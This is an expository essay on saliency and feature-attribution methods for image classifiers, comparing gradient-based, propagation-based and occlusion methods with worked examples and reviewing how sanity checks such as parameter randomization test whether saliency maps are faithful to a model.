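# Saliency methods that are correct for any model, and the difficulty of measuring how robust they are

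## Saliency maps and the three meanings of robustness

A saliency method scores each feature of an input by its importance to a trained machine-learning model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the scores, together called a saliency map, are usually shown as a heatmap over the image. For a text model, the features are words. Many researchers call these feature attribution methods. For *Saliency Cards* (2023), Boggust, Suresh and colleagues reviewed 25 papers that propose such methods and interviewed nine people with a use for them. One, a radiologist, hoped that a map would suggest which parts of a scan to examine. Another, a fairness researcher, checks whether a model's decision changes when a sensitive attribute such as race changes. Both uses depend on the map correctly showing which features matter to the model.

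*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) writes a saliency map as E = g(f, x), where f is the model, x is the input and g is the saliency method. The model f includes its parameters, the numbers learned in training. For a classifier, f(x) is usually the logit of one class, which is its raw score before the classifier converts scores into probabilities. Because E depends on both f and g, a reader can't tell from a strange-looking map alone whether the model or the saliency method is responsible.

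### The standard methods

The model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ is small enough to check by hand. At the input x = (1, 5) its output is 8.

The simplest method is the gradient, usually credited to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). It scores each feature by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature. For the small model, the map is (3, 1) at every input. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which gives (3, 5) at the input (1, 5) and reverses the ranking. Both maps are correct, because a small increase in x₁ raises the output more than the same increase in x₂, but x₂ contributes 5 of the output's 8. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the first kind of score local attribution and the second global attribution.

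Gradients can miss an input's effect when the model's output flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and zero otherwise. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat beyond x = 1. The paper's method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input x′ (for images, often a black picture) to x, then multiplies the average by x − x′. In the example, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, this gives x a score of 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

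Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found a different weakness, that a pixel's derivative can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. To reduce this effect, SmoothGrad adds random noise to copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. Using more than about 50 copies made little further visible difference.

To compute a gradient, software passes a signal backward through the network's layers, and the signal stops at any ReLU unit that was off for the given input. Guided backpropagation also stops negative signals at every ReLU. This gives sharper pictures, but *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), which introduced the method, notes that the result is no longer a true gradient.

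*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduces a saliency method of the same name for convolutional networks, whose inner layers produce grids of numbers that show where in the image some pattern occurs. The method takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid, averages it to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells for the VGG network), and the method can't produce one for a model without convolutional layers.

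Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it backward one layer at a time. It divides each unit's share among the units below in proportion to their contributions to that unit, where each contribution is the weight times the activation (z in the table below). Occlusion replaces a feature, or a patch of pixels, with zero or grey and records how far the output drops, which requires no access to the inside of the model.

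| Method | Score | Map of 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ | (3, 1) |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | (3, 5) |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα | (3, 5) with x′ = (0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | mean of ∂f/∂xᵢ over noisy copies of x | (3, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | ∂f/∂xᵢ, with negative signals stopped at each ReLU | (3, 1) |
| Grad-CAM | ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is a grid and αₖ the mean of ∂f/∂Aᵏ | none |
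| LRP | unit j passes the fraction zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ of its share to unit i | (3, 5) |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) | (3, 5) |

The agreement on (3, 5) follows from a result by Ancona and colleagues, who proved that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion give the same scores for any linear model when the baseline is zero. The methods can differ on other models. For f(x) = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), occlusion scores each feature 1, since removing either one reduces the output to zero, while Integrated Gradients scores each 0.5. Removing both features lowers the output by only 1, so the occlusion scores correctly measure single removals, but their sum is too large. The Integrated Gradients scores have the correct sum but understate the effect of each single removal. The general reason, according to Ancona and colleagues, is that one number per feature cannot represent interactions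 between features. We can therefore judge whether a map is correct only after specifying what its scores should measure.

### Three properties under one name

Papers on saliency methods use "robust" for at least three properties, and a method can have one without the others.

One meaning of robustness is input stability, which the literature often calls attributional robustness. It means that the map g(f, x) should change little when x changes slightly. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) argues for this property and proposes measuring it by the largest change in the map relative to the change in the input. In one of the paper's examples, a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog moved the classifier's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map changed greatly. Input stability is easy to confuse with adversarial robustness,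 which is a property of f alone and describes how well the model keeps its *prediction* when someone deliberately changes the input slightly.

Another is stability when the parameters change but the behaviour does not. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, however different their insides, and they require a method to give such networks identical maps. They name this requirement implementation invariance. Their counterexample uses these two networks:

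- f₁(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- f₂(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

f₁ and f₂ have the same output for every input; at x = (3, 1), both output 1. But the LRP rule in the table gives (1.5, −0.5) for f₁ and (2, −1) for f₂. The gradient is (1, −1) for both, because a derivative depends only on the function, not on how the network computes it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad also depends only on the function.

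But the verdict on LRP depends on whether the rule also gives the constant −1 inside each network a share of the relevance. It does in the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse. On networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, that version reduces to gradient times input, and both maps are (3, −1).

Implementation invariance requires a method to give two models the same map only if their outputs are equal for every input, not just for the inputs in the available data. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the available data. Then the models 3x₁ + x₂ and 4x₁ make the same predictions on that data, so no accuracy test on it can distinguish them. Their gradient maps are (3, 1) and (4, 0). The maps should differ because the second model ignores x₂.

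The last property is correctness for every model the method may be applied to, whatever the model's parameters. A correct map is faithful, meaning that it shows what this particular model's output depends on, whether or not a person would expect it. A faithful map may not match the task ground truth, which is the regions that carry information about the label or that an expert would mark. For example, if a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water. Boggust and colleagues therefore warn against scoring maps by human-marked regions unless the tester already knows that the model relies on them. Parameter randomization tests, which check whether scrambling the model's parameters changes the map, test only one necessary condition for correctness.

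Boggust and colleagues also doubt that an ideal method exists. A map compresses a model's behaviour and has to leave something out, and users want different things kept. A computational biologist they interviewed needed maps with few highlighted features, while a developer of saliency methods wanted to see every feature the model used. This is a good argument against a single list of tests that every method must pass, but a weaker one against correctness, because someone who has decided what the scores should measure can still ask for a method that measures it on every model.

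A stable saliency method can still be incorrect. A method that returned the same picture for every model and input would be perfectly stable in both senses but worthless. Guided backpropagation is a less artificial example. On f₁ above, at any fixed x₁ greater than 1, the output falls steadily as x₂ rises from 0 to x₁ − 1. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation nevertheless gives x₂ a score of zero at every input, because the signal that reaches x₂ is always negative and the method discards it. Around x = (3, 1), the map stays at (1, 0) under small changes to the input, so it has input stability even though its score for x₂ is wrong.

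### Adapting the model

Model adaptation means training or fine-tuning a model so that a saliency method's maps, or a test of those maps, work properly on it. (Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model.) Model adaptation replaces f with a new model f′ and leaves g unchanged.

One reason researchers change a model or its training is to get better maps. Grad-CAM's forerunner, CAM, worked only on networks that average their last grids and feed the averages straight to the output, so users of other networks had to rebuild and retrain them. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this raised a VGG network's classification error from about 30% to about 33%, and they presented avoiding this loss of accuracy as an advantage of Grad-CAM. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also made gradient maps sharper, and that the cleanest maps came from combining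 this with SmoothGrad after training.

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, adapt a classifier by fine-tuning it until erasing the parts of an image that carry no information about the label no longer disturbs its output. They then find the smallest region that preserves the prediction. On their three image datasets, the adapted classifier f′ gave the same answer as the original f on at least 99.5% of the images. However, the map g(f′, x) describes f′, and agreement on data does not guarantee that it also describes f, as the pair 3x₁ + x₂ and 4x₁ shows.

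The other reason to adapt a model is to make a test valid. A natural way to check a map is to delete the pixels it ranks lowest and see whether the prediction changes. But a photograph with half its pixels greyed out is out-of-distribution, unlike the images the model was trained on. Bhalla and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates cows from camels. Painting the sky a uniform colour may change its answer drastically even if the sky played no part in the original decision, so a poor result may be due to the map or to the unfamiliar input. The remove-and-retrain test, which they also describe, avoids this problem by training new models on images with the pixels already removed, but these are not the model whose map was being tested.

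Both uses of adaptation depend on the fact that a map belongs to a model–method pair, meaning one trained model and one saliency method. Baniecki and colleagues showed how much the model can matter by comparing three versions of one chest X-ray classifier, two of them fine-tuned to shift their Grad-CAM maps in opposite directions. The three versions predicted atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, about equally well, with an AUC of 0.83 or 0.84 (AUC is a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the hit rate, which is how often the map's peak fell inside the region that radiologists had marked, was 0.11 for the original, 0.58 for one fine-tuned version and 0.03 for the other. A benchmark that used only the original would therefore have given Grad-CAM a far lower score than one that used only the better-aligned version, even though the saliency method was the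 same.

We can't tell from these numbers whether Grad-CAM was right. Fine-tuning may have changed which part of the lung the classifier uses, in which case the maps should have changed too. Or the classifier may have kept using much the same evidence even though its maps changed. Instability is ambiguous in the same way. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine a classifier that gives weight to background noise, unevenly from one image to the next. They think its map should probably include the noisy pixels if it is meant for someone debugging the classifier, in which case an erratic map is accurate. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished between errors in the model, errors in the method and side effects of altering the image.

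## Why a saliency method should be correct for every model

If a saliency method were correct for every model, anything odd in a saliency map would come from the model or the input. A developer could then use the maps to look for faults in a model without first checking whether the method works on that model.

Let r(f, x) be the correct map for the model f at the input x, meaning the scores that an error-free measurement of the chosen kind of importance would give. A method g is correct for every model if g(f, x) = r(f, x) for every input x and every model f, whatever its parameters. When the parameters change, the map must therefore change if what the output depends on has changed, and stay the same if it hasn't.

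For a saliency method to be correct whatever a model's parameters are, its output must depend on those parameters. An edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp transitions in a picture, gives the same result whatever the parameters because it never uses the model, so it can't explain the model either.

Requiring a saliency method to be correct for every model is empty unless someone fixes r before looking at g. If importance is defined as the partial derivative, the gradient is correct for every model by definition. But users usually want to know something else, such as which parts of a picture the answer depended on. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) ask for falsifiable claims about saliency methods, and they take two modest rules from Sundararajan and colleagues. The first requires a non-zero score for a feature if an input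 and a baseline differ only in that feature and the model's predictions for them differ. The second requires a score of zero for any feature the model doesn't depend on. The gradient breaks the first rule wherever a model's output has risen and then flattened out, as with 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Leavitt and Morcos also want identical maps for any two networks whose outputs agree across a dataset. This requirement is too strong, because models such as 3x₁ + x₂ and 4x₁ can agree on a dataset and still use different features. Implementation invariance avoids the problem, since it applies only to models whose outputs agree on every input.

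### The parameter randomization test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known check on whether maps change when they should, the parameter randomization test, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compared a method's map for a trained network with its map for the same network after replacing trained parameters with random ones. They randomized layers either cumulatively from the output layer down, until nothing learned was left (the cascading version), or one at a time, keeping the others as trained (the independent version). Their largest network was Inception v3, a photograph classifier trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 stages. They also used smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

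To compare two maps, they used rank correlation, computed on both the signed scores and their absolute values, and two measures of visual similarity. One of these, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so these methods passed. The guided backpropagation maps hardly changed however much of the network was random, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The result for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues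 (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, attribute the lasting outline to multiplying by the input, which carries the picture's structure into the map whatever the parameters are. They also found that conclusions from images did not directly apply to text.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorized over 95% of them. Such a network can only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit in an MNIST image, and a person could easily mistake the map for a sensible explanation.

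*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) later explained why some methods fail. It studied methods that replace the gradient's backward pass with different rules, and found that guided backpropagation, the most common variants of LRP and several related methods produce maps that barely depend on the later layers. Of the methods it studied, only DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input instead of derivatives, did not have this problem.

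The LRP variant called α1β0 passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices pushes every starting vector toward the same direction. For example, suppose every layer uses a matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Relevance that starts on the first output, (1, 0), becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). Relevance that starts on the second output, (0, 1), ends at (0.496, 0.504). After three layers, the maps for the two classes are almost equal. Sixt and colleagues saw this in VGG-16, where the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one image were nearly identical. The basic LRP rule keeps negative contributions and doesn't have this problem.

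Guided backpropagation fails for another reason. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends earlier work by Nie and colleagues on a network with one hidden layer and random weights. A hidden unit is on only if its weight vector has a positive dot product with the input x. The gradient adds up the weight vectors of these units with positive and negative signs, so they largely cancel. Guided backpropagation drops the negative terms, and the remaining vectors add up to roughly the direction of x. With enough hidden units, the map approximates the input image, whichever random weights are drawn. Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps represent the input information a network uses, not how important that information is. If they are right, guided backpropagation doesn't measure what people use saliency maps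 to find out.

### What a pass or a failure means

Researchers soon began using the test to rank methods, with the largest change in the map counting as the best result. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, partly because of the similarity measure. The formula for SSIM includes the covariance between the two maps in each patch, which is about zero for two unrelated pictures of random noise, so their SSIM is close to its minimum. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradient maps of ReLU networks look much like noise, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with the model.

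Another objection is that cascading randomization begins at the top, so the lower layers keep what they learned until the last stages. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layers above them can, and a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after those layers are randomized. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. If two equally large groups of units feed into a randomized unit, and every activation in one group is at least ten times every activation in the other, the formula of Binder and colleagues gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more.

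Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The model had hardly changed, so a correct saliency map should hardly have changed either. A method could do better on the randomization test only by being less faithful to the model.

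They also found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants, which do badly under randomization, clearly beat the gradient methods on an occlusion test. That test covers the highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies and records how far the prediction drops. Zheng and colleagues trace both results to the same cause, so the occlusion result doesn't show that guided backpropagation is correct. A map that resembles the input probably marks the object in it, and blurring the object lowers the prediction whether or not the map contains any information about the model.

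The result of the test also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only the digit. An untrained network may well respond to the digit, as a trained one does, so similar maps could be correct for both. They designed tasks on which the two networks should respond to different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were damaged. The guided backpropagation maps for this network clearly differed from those for an untrained network. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation.

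The experiment does not support a conclusion that strong. A method that is correct for every model must also be correct on ordinary MNIST, and success on one task doesn't make up for failure on another. The experiment does show that similar maps on ordinary MNIST are weak evidence of failure.

The outcome can also depend on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied one variant of guided backpropagation to several object detectors, and only one detector failed the test. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (Sriram and Conati, 2023) compared seven methods on five networks and 900 ImageNet images, randomizing one layer at a time. Guided backpropagation's maps changed less on VGG-16 and two ResNets than on Inception v3 and MobileNetV2. A result from this test therefore applies to a particular pair of model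 and method.

Sriram and Conati also noticed that nobody had said how much a map must change for a method to pass. They required an average SSIM below 0.99, and all seven methods passed, including guided backpropagation. This limit is very lenient, because it counts two maps with an SSIM of 0.98 as different, while viewers in the image-quality study it was taken from judged the similarity of two pictures with that score to be "good". Sriram and Conati add, citing correspondence with Adebayo, that the 2018 code for guided backpropagation was flawed. But Sixt and colleagues used other software and also found that guided backpropagation's maps stayed identical when they randomized the last layer, so the method's failure probably doesn't come from that code.

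In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. Their first version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps, and randomizes the network from the bottom layer up. Averaging made the gradient methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation, as the objection about noise predicts. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only about a tenth of the difference.

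Their second version doesn't compare the two maps directly. It measures the entropy of each map's scores, which is high when the scores are spread over many values, and calculates

(entropy after full randomization − entropy before) / entropy before.

The idea is that a random model should have a less orderly map. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. This ranking deserves some caution because entropy ignores where in the image the scores are. If randomization moved the highlight from a dog to the grass beside it without changing the spread of scores, the result would still be zero. In some settings, purely random maps also outranked Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad by a small margin.

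Hedström and colleagues then rated the reliability of the tests by checking whether their results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. One of the two repaired versions scored higher than the original in all 16 settings, though often by less than the margin of error. The highest rating was 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Every method they tried changed somewhat under randomization, so all of them passed when the test was treated as a yes-or-no question, which is the only use Binder and colleagues had recommended for it.

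A correct method must still pass the randomization test, provided that the randomization changes what the output depends on. If the right maps for two models differ and a method gives both the same map, it is wrong about at least one of them. But an incorrect method can also pass. For example, a method could compute the gradient and then swap the highest scores with the lowest, so that 3x₁ + x₂ gets the map (1, 3) instead of (3, 1). Randomization changes these maps as much as it changes the gradient's, so the method passes if the gradient does, even though it ranks the inputs in the wrong order.

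### Maps that change when they should stay the same

A randomization test also can't detect a map that changes when it shouldn't. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested for this by adding a constant to the input and adjusting the model to cancel it. They call the property they tested input invariance, which means that a transformation of the input that makes no difference to the model should make no difference to the map.

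Gradient times input fails on a model with a single weight. If the output is 2x, then at x = 0.5 the output is 1 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Now suppose every input increases by 1, as it would if a camera's brightness scale started at 1 instead of 0, and the model gets a bias of −2 to compensate. The input is now 1.5 and the output is still 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1, but the score is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

Kindermans and colleagues made the same comparison with two MNIST networks, one for pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other for values from −1 to 0. The networks differed only in their first-layer biases, and both were 98.3% accurate. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave both networks the same maps. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave them different maps.

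Implementation invariance allows 2x and 2x − 2 to have different maps, because the two models give different outputs for the same number and so aren't functionally equivalent. The score of 3 correctly measures how far the second model's output rises as its input goes from 0 to 1.5, but zero stood for black on the old scale and stands for something darker than black on the new one. Integrated Gradients with black as its baseline gives 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1 before the shift and 2 × (1.5 − 1) = 1 after it. The scores match only if the baseline still corresponds to the same original picture. When Kindermans and colleagues added a pattern that varied from pixel to pixel, a uniformly black image no longer did, and the maps differed again. Therefore, r has to specify the baseline.

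Guided backpropagation passes this test but fails implementation invariance. Suppose a model has a single input x₁ and outputs y = x₁ directly. It has no ReLU, so the score of x₁ is 1 at every input. A second model computes the same function as ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁). At x₁ = −1, its first unit is off and lets no signal through. Its second unit is on, but its output is subtracted, so it receives a signal of −1, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals. The score of x₁ in the second model is therefore 0.

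A small addition to the example shows the opposite error, in which the map stays the same while the model's behaviour changes. In ReLU(x₁) − c · ReLU(−x₁), with c positive, the output at x₁ = −1 is −c and the derivative is c, but guided backpropagation gives a score of 0 for every c.

Kindermans and colleagues expected the plain gradient to also differ between networks that make identical predictions with different weights. But if two networks give the same output for every input, their gradients are the same too, a property called implementation invariance.

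### Faithfulness and task ground truth

So far, "correct" has meant faithful to the model. Many evaluations instead score maps against the task's ground truth, and a map can meet either standard without meeting the other.

Yona and Greenfeld made pictures that each placed an image from one group of classes (such as espresso and banana) beside an image from another (such as baboon and payphone). Only the image from the first group determined the label. They fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy on this task. For an espresso beside a baboon, its saliency maps marked only the espresso, so they were faithful to the network and matched the task ground truth. Before fine-tuning, the network's maps marked both halves. Those maps were probably faithful too, since the network hadn't yet been trained to ignore the baboon, but they didn't match the task ground truth.

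Suppose a digit classifier bases its answer on one pixel in the corner of the image. An edge detector would trace the digit and match the task ground truth, but its output would be wrong as an explanation of the classifier. Leavitt and Morcos think this kind of error is easy to miss with real methods, because gradient-based maps tend to emphasise edges and people find edges striking.

Faithfulness is the only sensible standard for a saliency method meant to be correct for every model. The task ground truth is the same for all models, so a method that always matched it would give the same map for a given input whatever the model's parameters. Disagreements between a faithful map and the ground truth often matter most to a developer, because they show a model using the wrong evidence. Adaptation can reduce these disagreements by changing the model, as Bhalla and colleagues do with their fine-tuning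 procedure, Distractor Erasure Tuning.

Faithfulness is much harder to check, however, because there is generally no independent record of what a network relies on. Yona and Greenfeld knew the correct maps only because they had designed tasks in which a network had to use one object and ignore the other to be accurate.

### Reasons for leaving the model alone

A hospital that wants to know why its classifier flagged a scan needs a saliency map of that classifier. Adaptation produces a different classifier, and an accurate map of the new one may not explain why the original flagged the scan. The hospital could switch to the adapted classifier so that future maps describe the model in use. But it would have to test the new model's errors again, and it would still have no explanation for the old model's past decisions.

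People outside the organisation that built a model often can't adapt it. An auditor who has a copy of the model can compute a gradient from the parameters and one input. For occlusion, the auditor only needs to run the model. Fine-tuning requires suitable training images, computing power and permission to alter the model, and a developer may refuse to provide any of these.

Needing to fine-tune models also makes them harder to compare. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of a classifier relies less on the background than the old one. If both versions need fine-tuning before their saliency maps can be trusted, a difference between the maps may reflect a real difference between the versions, or only that the fine-tuning worked better on one of them.

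Finally, the reader of a map from an adapted model has to trust that the developer adapted the model properly, and can do little to check. The chest X-ray classifiers of Baniecki and colleagues, for example, were about equally accurate but had very different maps. A developer who wants a model to look trustworthy has a reason to fine-tune it until its maps mark the regions an expert would mark, whatever the model actually uses. If the saliency method were correct for every model, the reader wouldn't need to know how the developer had trained the model.

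These reasons for wanting such a method don't show that one exists, and impossibility theorems limit what some families of methods can achieve. One can also object that nobody needs a method to be correct for every model. Binder and colleagues remark that a network with randomized layers is implausible given its training data and has no connection to how people use a well-trained model. Yona and Greenfeld suggest asking which method is best for a given task instead of trying to rule methods out altogether. This advice is sensible for someone who works with a single well-understood model, but it is less useful for debugging, where the model may have faults that nobody has foreseen. A method known to work only on models without faults could fail when someone needs it to find them.

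A correct map may also be of little help to its reader. Leavitt and Morcos cite two experiments with human subjects. In one, saliency maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images. In the other, they only weakly improved people's predictions for new images. The maps in these studies may have been wrong, so we can't tell from the results how much correct maps would help. But even a perfect map gives only one number per feature, and it can show that a classifier used the region around a dog's head without showing how the classifier used that region.

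In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin rejects explaining black box models for important decisions and calls for models that people can understand directly. For example, anyone can read off what the model 3x₁ + x₂ does from its two weights, so there is no separate explanation that might be wrong. Like adaptation, her proposal changes the model rather than the saliency method. Unlike most adaptation, it ensures that the model people explain is the one they use, and nobody has to take the model's preparation on trust.

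The proposal applies only where an interpretable model can do the job well enough. Such a model often has a good chance when the inputs are a short list of meaningful variables, such as a patient's age and test results, and then building one is probably better than looking for a perfect saliency method. It is much harder with raw pixels, because a weight on a single pixel means little. The proposal also requires control over the model. An auditor judging a deep network that a company already uses can't replace it with a simpler one, and still needs a method that works on the existing network.

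## How a map can change while the predictions stay the same

Two classifiers can make the same prediction for every image and still have different saliency maps. Sometimes the difference comes from an error in the saliency method. But a classifier's predictions don't determine its gradient, so a gradient map can change and still record the gradient accurately. Two models that agree on all the available images may also use different evidence, in which case their maps ought to differ.

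### Adding the same term to every logit

Consider a classifier with three inputs and three classes, whose logits are (2x₁, x₂, 0). To turn logits into probabilities, most classifiers use the softmax function, which gives class i the probability

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

where fᵢ is the logit of class i. At the input (1, 1, 1), the logits are (2, 1, 0) and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

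Adding 10x₃ to all three logits makes them (12, 11, 10) at the same input. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(10x₃), which cancels, so the probabilities don't change at any input. But the gradient of the first logit changes from (2, 0, 0) to (2, 0, 10). Someone reading the new map would conclude that x₃ matters most, although the classifier's predictions don't depend on it.

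*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that any other function of the input would cancel in the same way. Training doesn't rule out such a term, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities.

Other saliency methods have the same problem when they explain a single logit. Setting x₃ to zero lowers the first logit by 10, so occlusion gives x₃ a score of 10. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero give it the same score.

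The new map is right if its scores should measure importance to the first logit, since raising x₃ by 0.1 raises that logit by 1, but it is wrong if they should explain why the classifier prefers class 1. By that second standard, the old map also had a fault, because it gave x₂ a score of zero even though raising x₂ makes class 1 less likely by making class 2 more likely.

One way to answer the user's question is to explain the logarithm of the probability instead of the logit. Its gradient is

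∇ log p₁ = ∇f₁ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ.

At (1, 1, 1) this gives (0.67, −0.24, 0) with or without the added term, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so the term's gradient cancels. Another way is to explain the difference between two logits. Here f₁ − f₂ is 2x₁ − x₂ for both classifiers, so the gradient is (2, −1, 0). DiffGradCAM, a later variant of Grad-CAM, uses such differences.

The choice of output also affects whether a method satisfies implementation invariance. The gradient of a single logit satisfies it if the logits are the output, because the two classifiers are then different functions and may have different maps. It fails if the probabilities are the output, because the classifiers are then functionally equivalent but their maps still differ.

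This ambiguity is specific to softmax. Chest X-ray classifiers usually give each disease its own yes-or-no probability p, because a patient can have several diseases at once. The logit is then log(p / (1 − p)), so two such classifiers with the same probabilities at every input also have the same logits and gradients.

### Another question the gradient may answer

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the gradient of a logit describes what makes an input typical of a class under the model, rather than how the model chooses between classes. One can treat exp(fᵢ(x)), divided by a constant, as the model's estimate of how likely the input x and class i are to occur together. Bayes' rule then converts these estimates into the softmax probabilities, so this reading fits the classifier's predictions. If all classes are equally common, the gradient of logit i shows which small changes would make the input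 more typical of class i. In the example, the term 10x₃ makes inputs with a high x₃ more typical of every class, so it doesn't help the model choose between them.

Srinivas and Fleuret used this reading to propose why the gradient maps of ordinary classifiers often look sensible, even though the training loss doesn't require it. They hypothesized that the picture of the data implicit in the logits happens to resemble real images. To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, in four ways: with ordinary training, with an added loss term that improved the match between the implicit picture and real images, with one that worsened the match, and with a penalty on large gradients.

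They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradient map ranked lowest with the image's average value, and measured the network's accuracy. The networks with the improved match and the gradient penalty kept their accuracy best, and the one with the worsened match did worst. This supports the hypothesis, though the networks started with different accuracies: 78.0% for ordinary training, 76.6% for the gradient penalty, 74.9% for the worsened match and 72.2% for the improved match.

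A second comparison removed one source of doubt by measuring accuracy only on the ordinary network and changing only which network supplied the maps. Maps from the network with the improved match and from the one with the gradient penalty were better than the ordinary network's own gradient map at identifying pixels the ordinary network could do without. This makes it harder to read a gradient map as a description of one particular model. The ordinary network's map may have been noisier, but the result also suggests that a map can do well on this kind of test by showing where the object is, whichever model it comes from.

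Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. For people who can't avoid them, they recommend only networks trained in one of the two helpful ways, which is a form of model adaptation. Judging by the example, the problem of a shared term, at least, can be solved without retraining by using the gradient of the log-probability, which ignores that term.

### A ripple too small to notice in the output

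Matching predictions also leave room for different gradients when the match is very close but not exact. Suppose someone adds 0.01·sin(100x₁) to a model's output. The output moves by at most 0.01, which an accuracy test would be unlikely to detect. The derivative with respect to x₁ changes by

0.01 · 100 · cos(100x₁) = cos(100x₁),

which can be anything from −1 to 1. The gradient map of 0.5x₁ + x₂, for example, is (0.5, 1) everywhere. With the ripple, the score of x₁ varies between −0.5 and 1.5, and it goes from one extreme to the other whenever x₁ changes by about 0.03. The more important feature according to the map therefore depends on a tiny difference in the input.

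A ripple ε·sin(mx) changes the output by at most ε and the derivative by up to mε. A narrower ripple has a larger m, so the gradient can change by any amount while the output barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret use this example to show that the gradient of the loss can be changed in this way too, even though a term shared by all logits can't affect it. For a class's own loss, this gradient is the negative of the gradient of the log-probability, so the remedy for the first problem is still vulnerable to the second.

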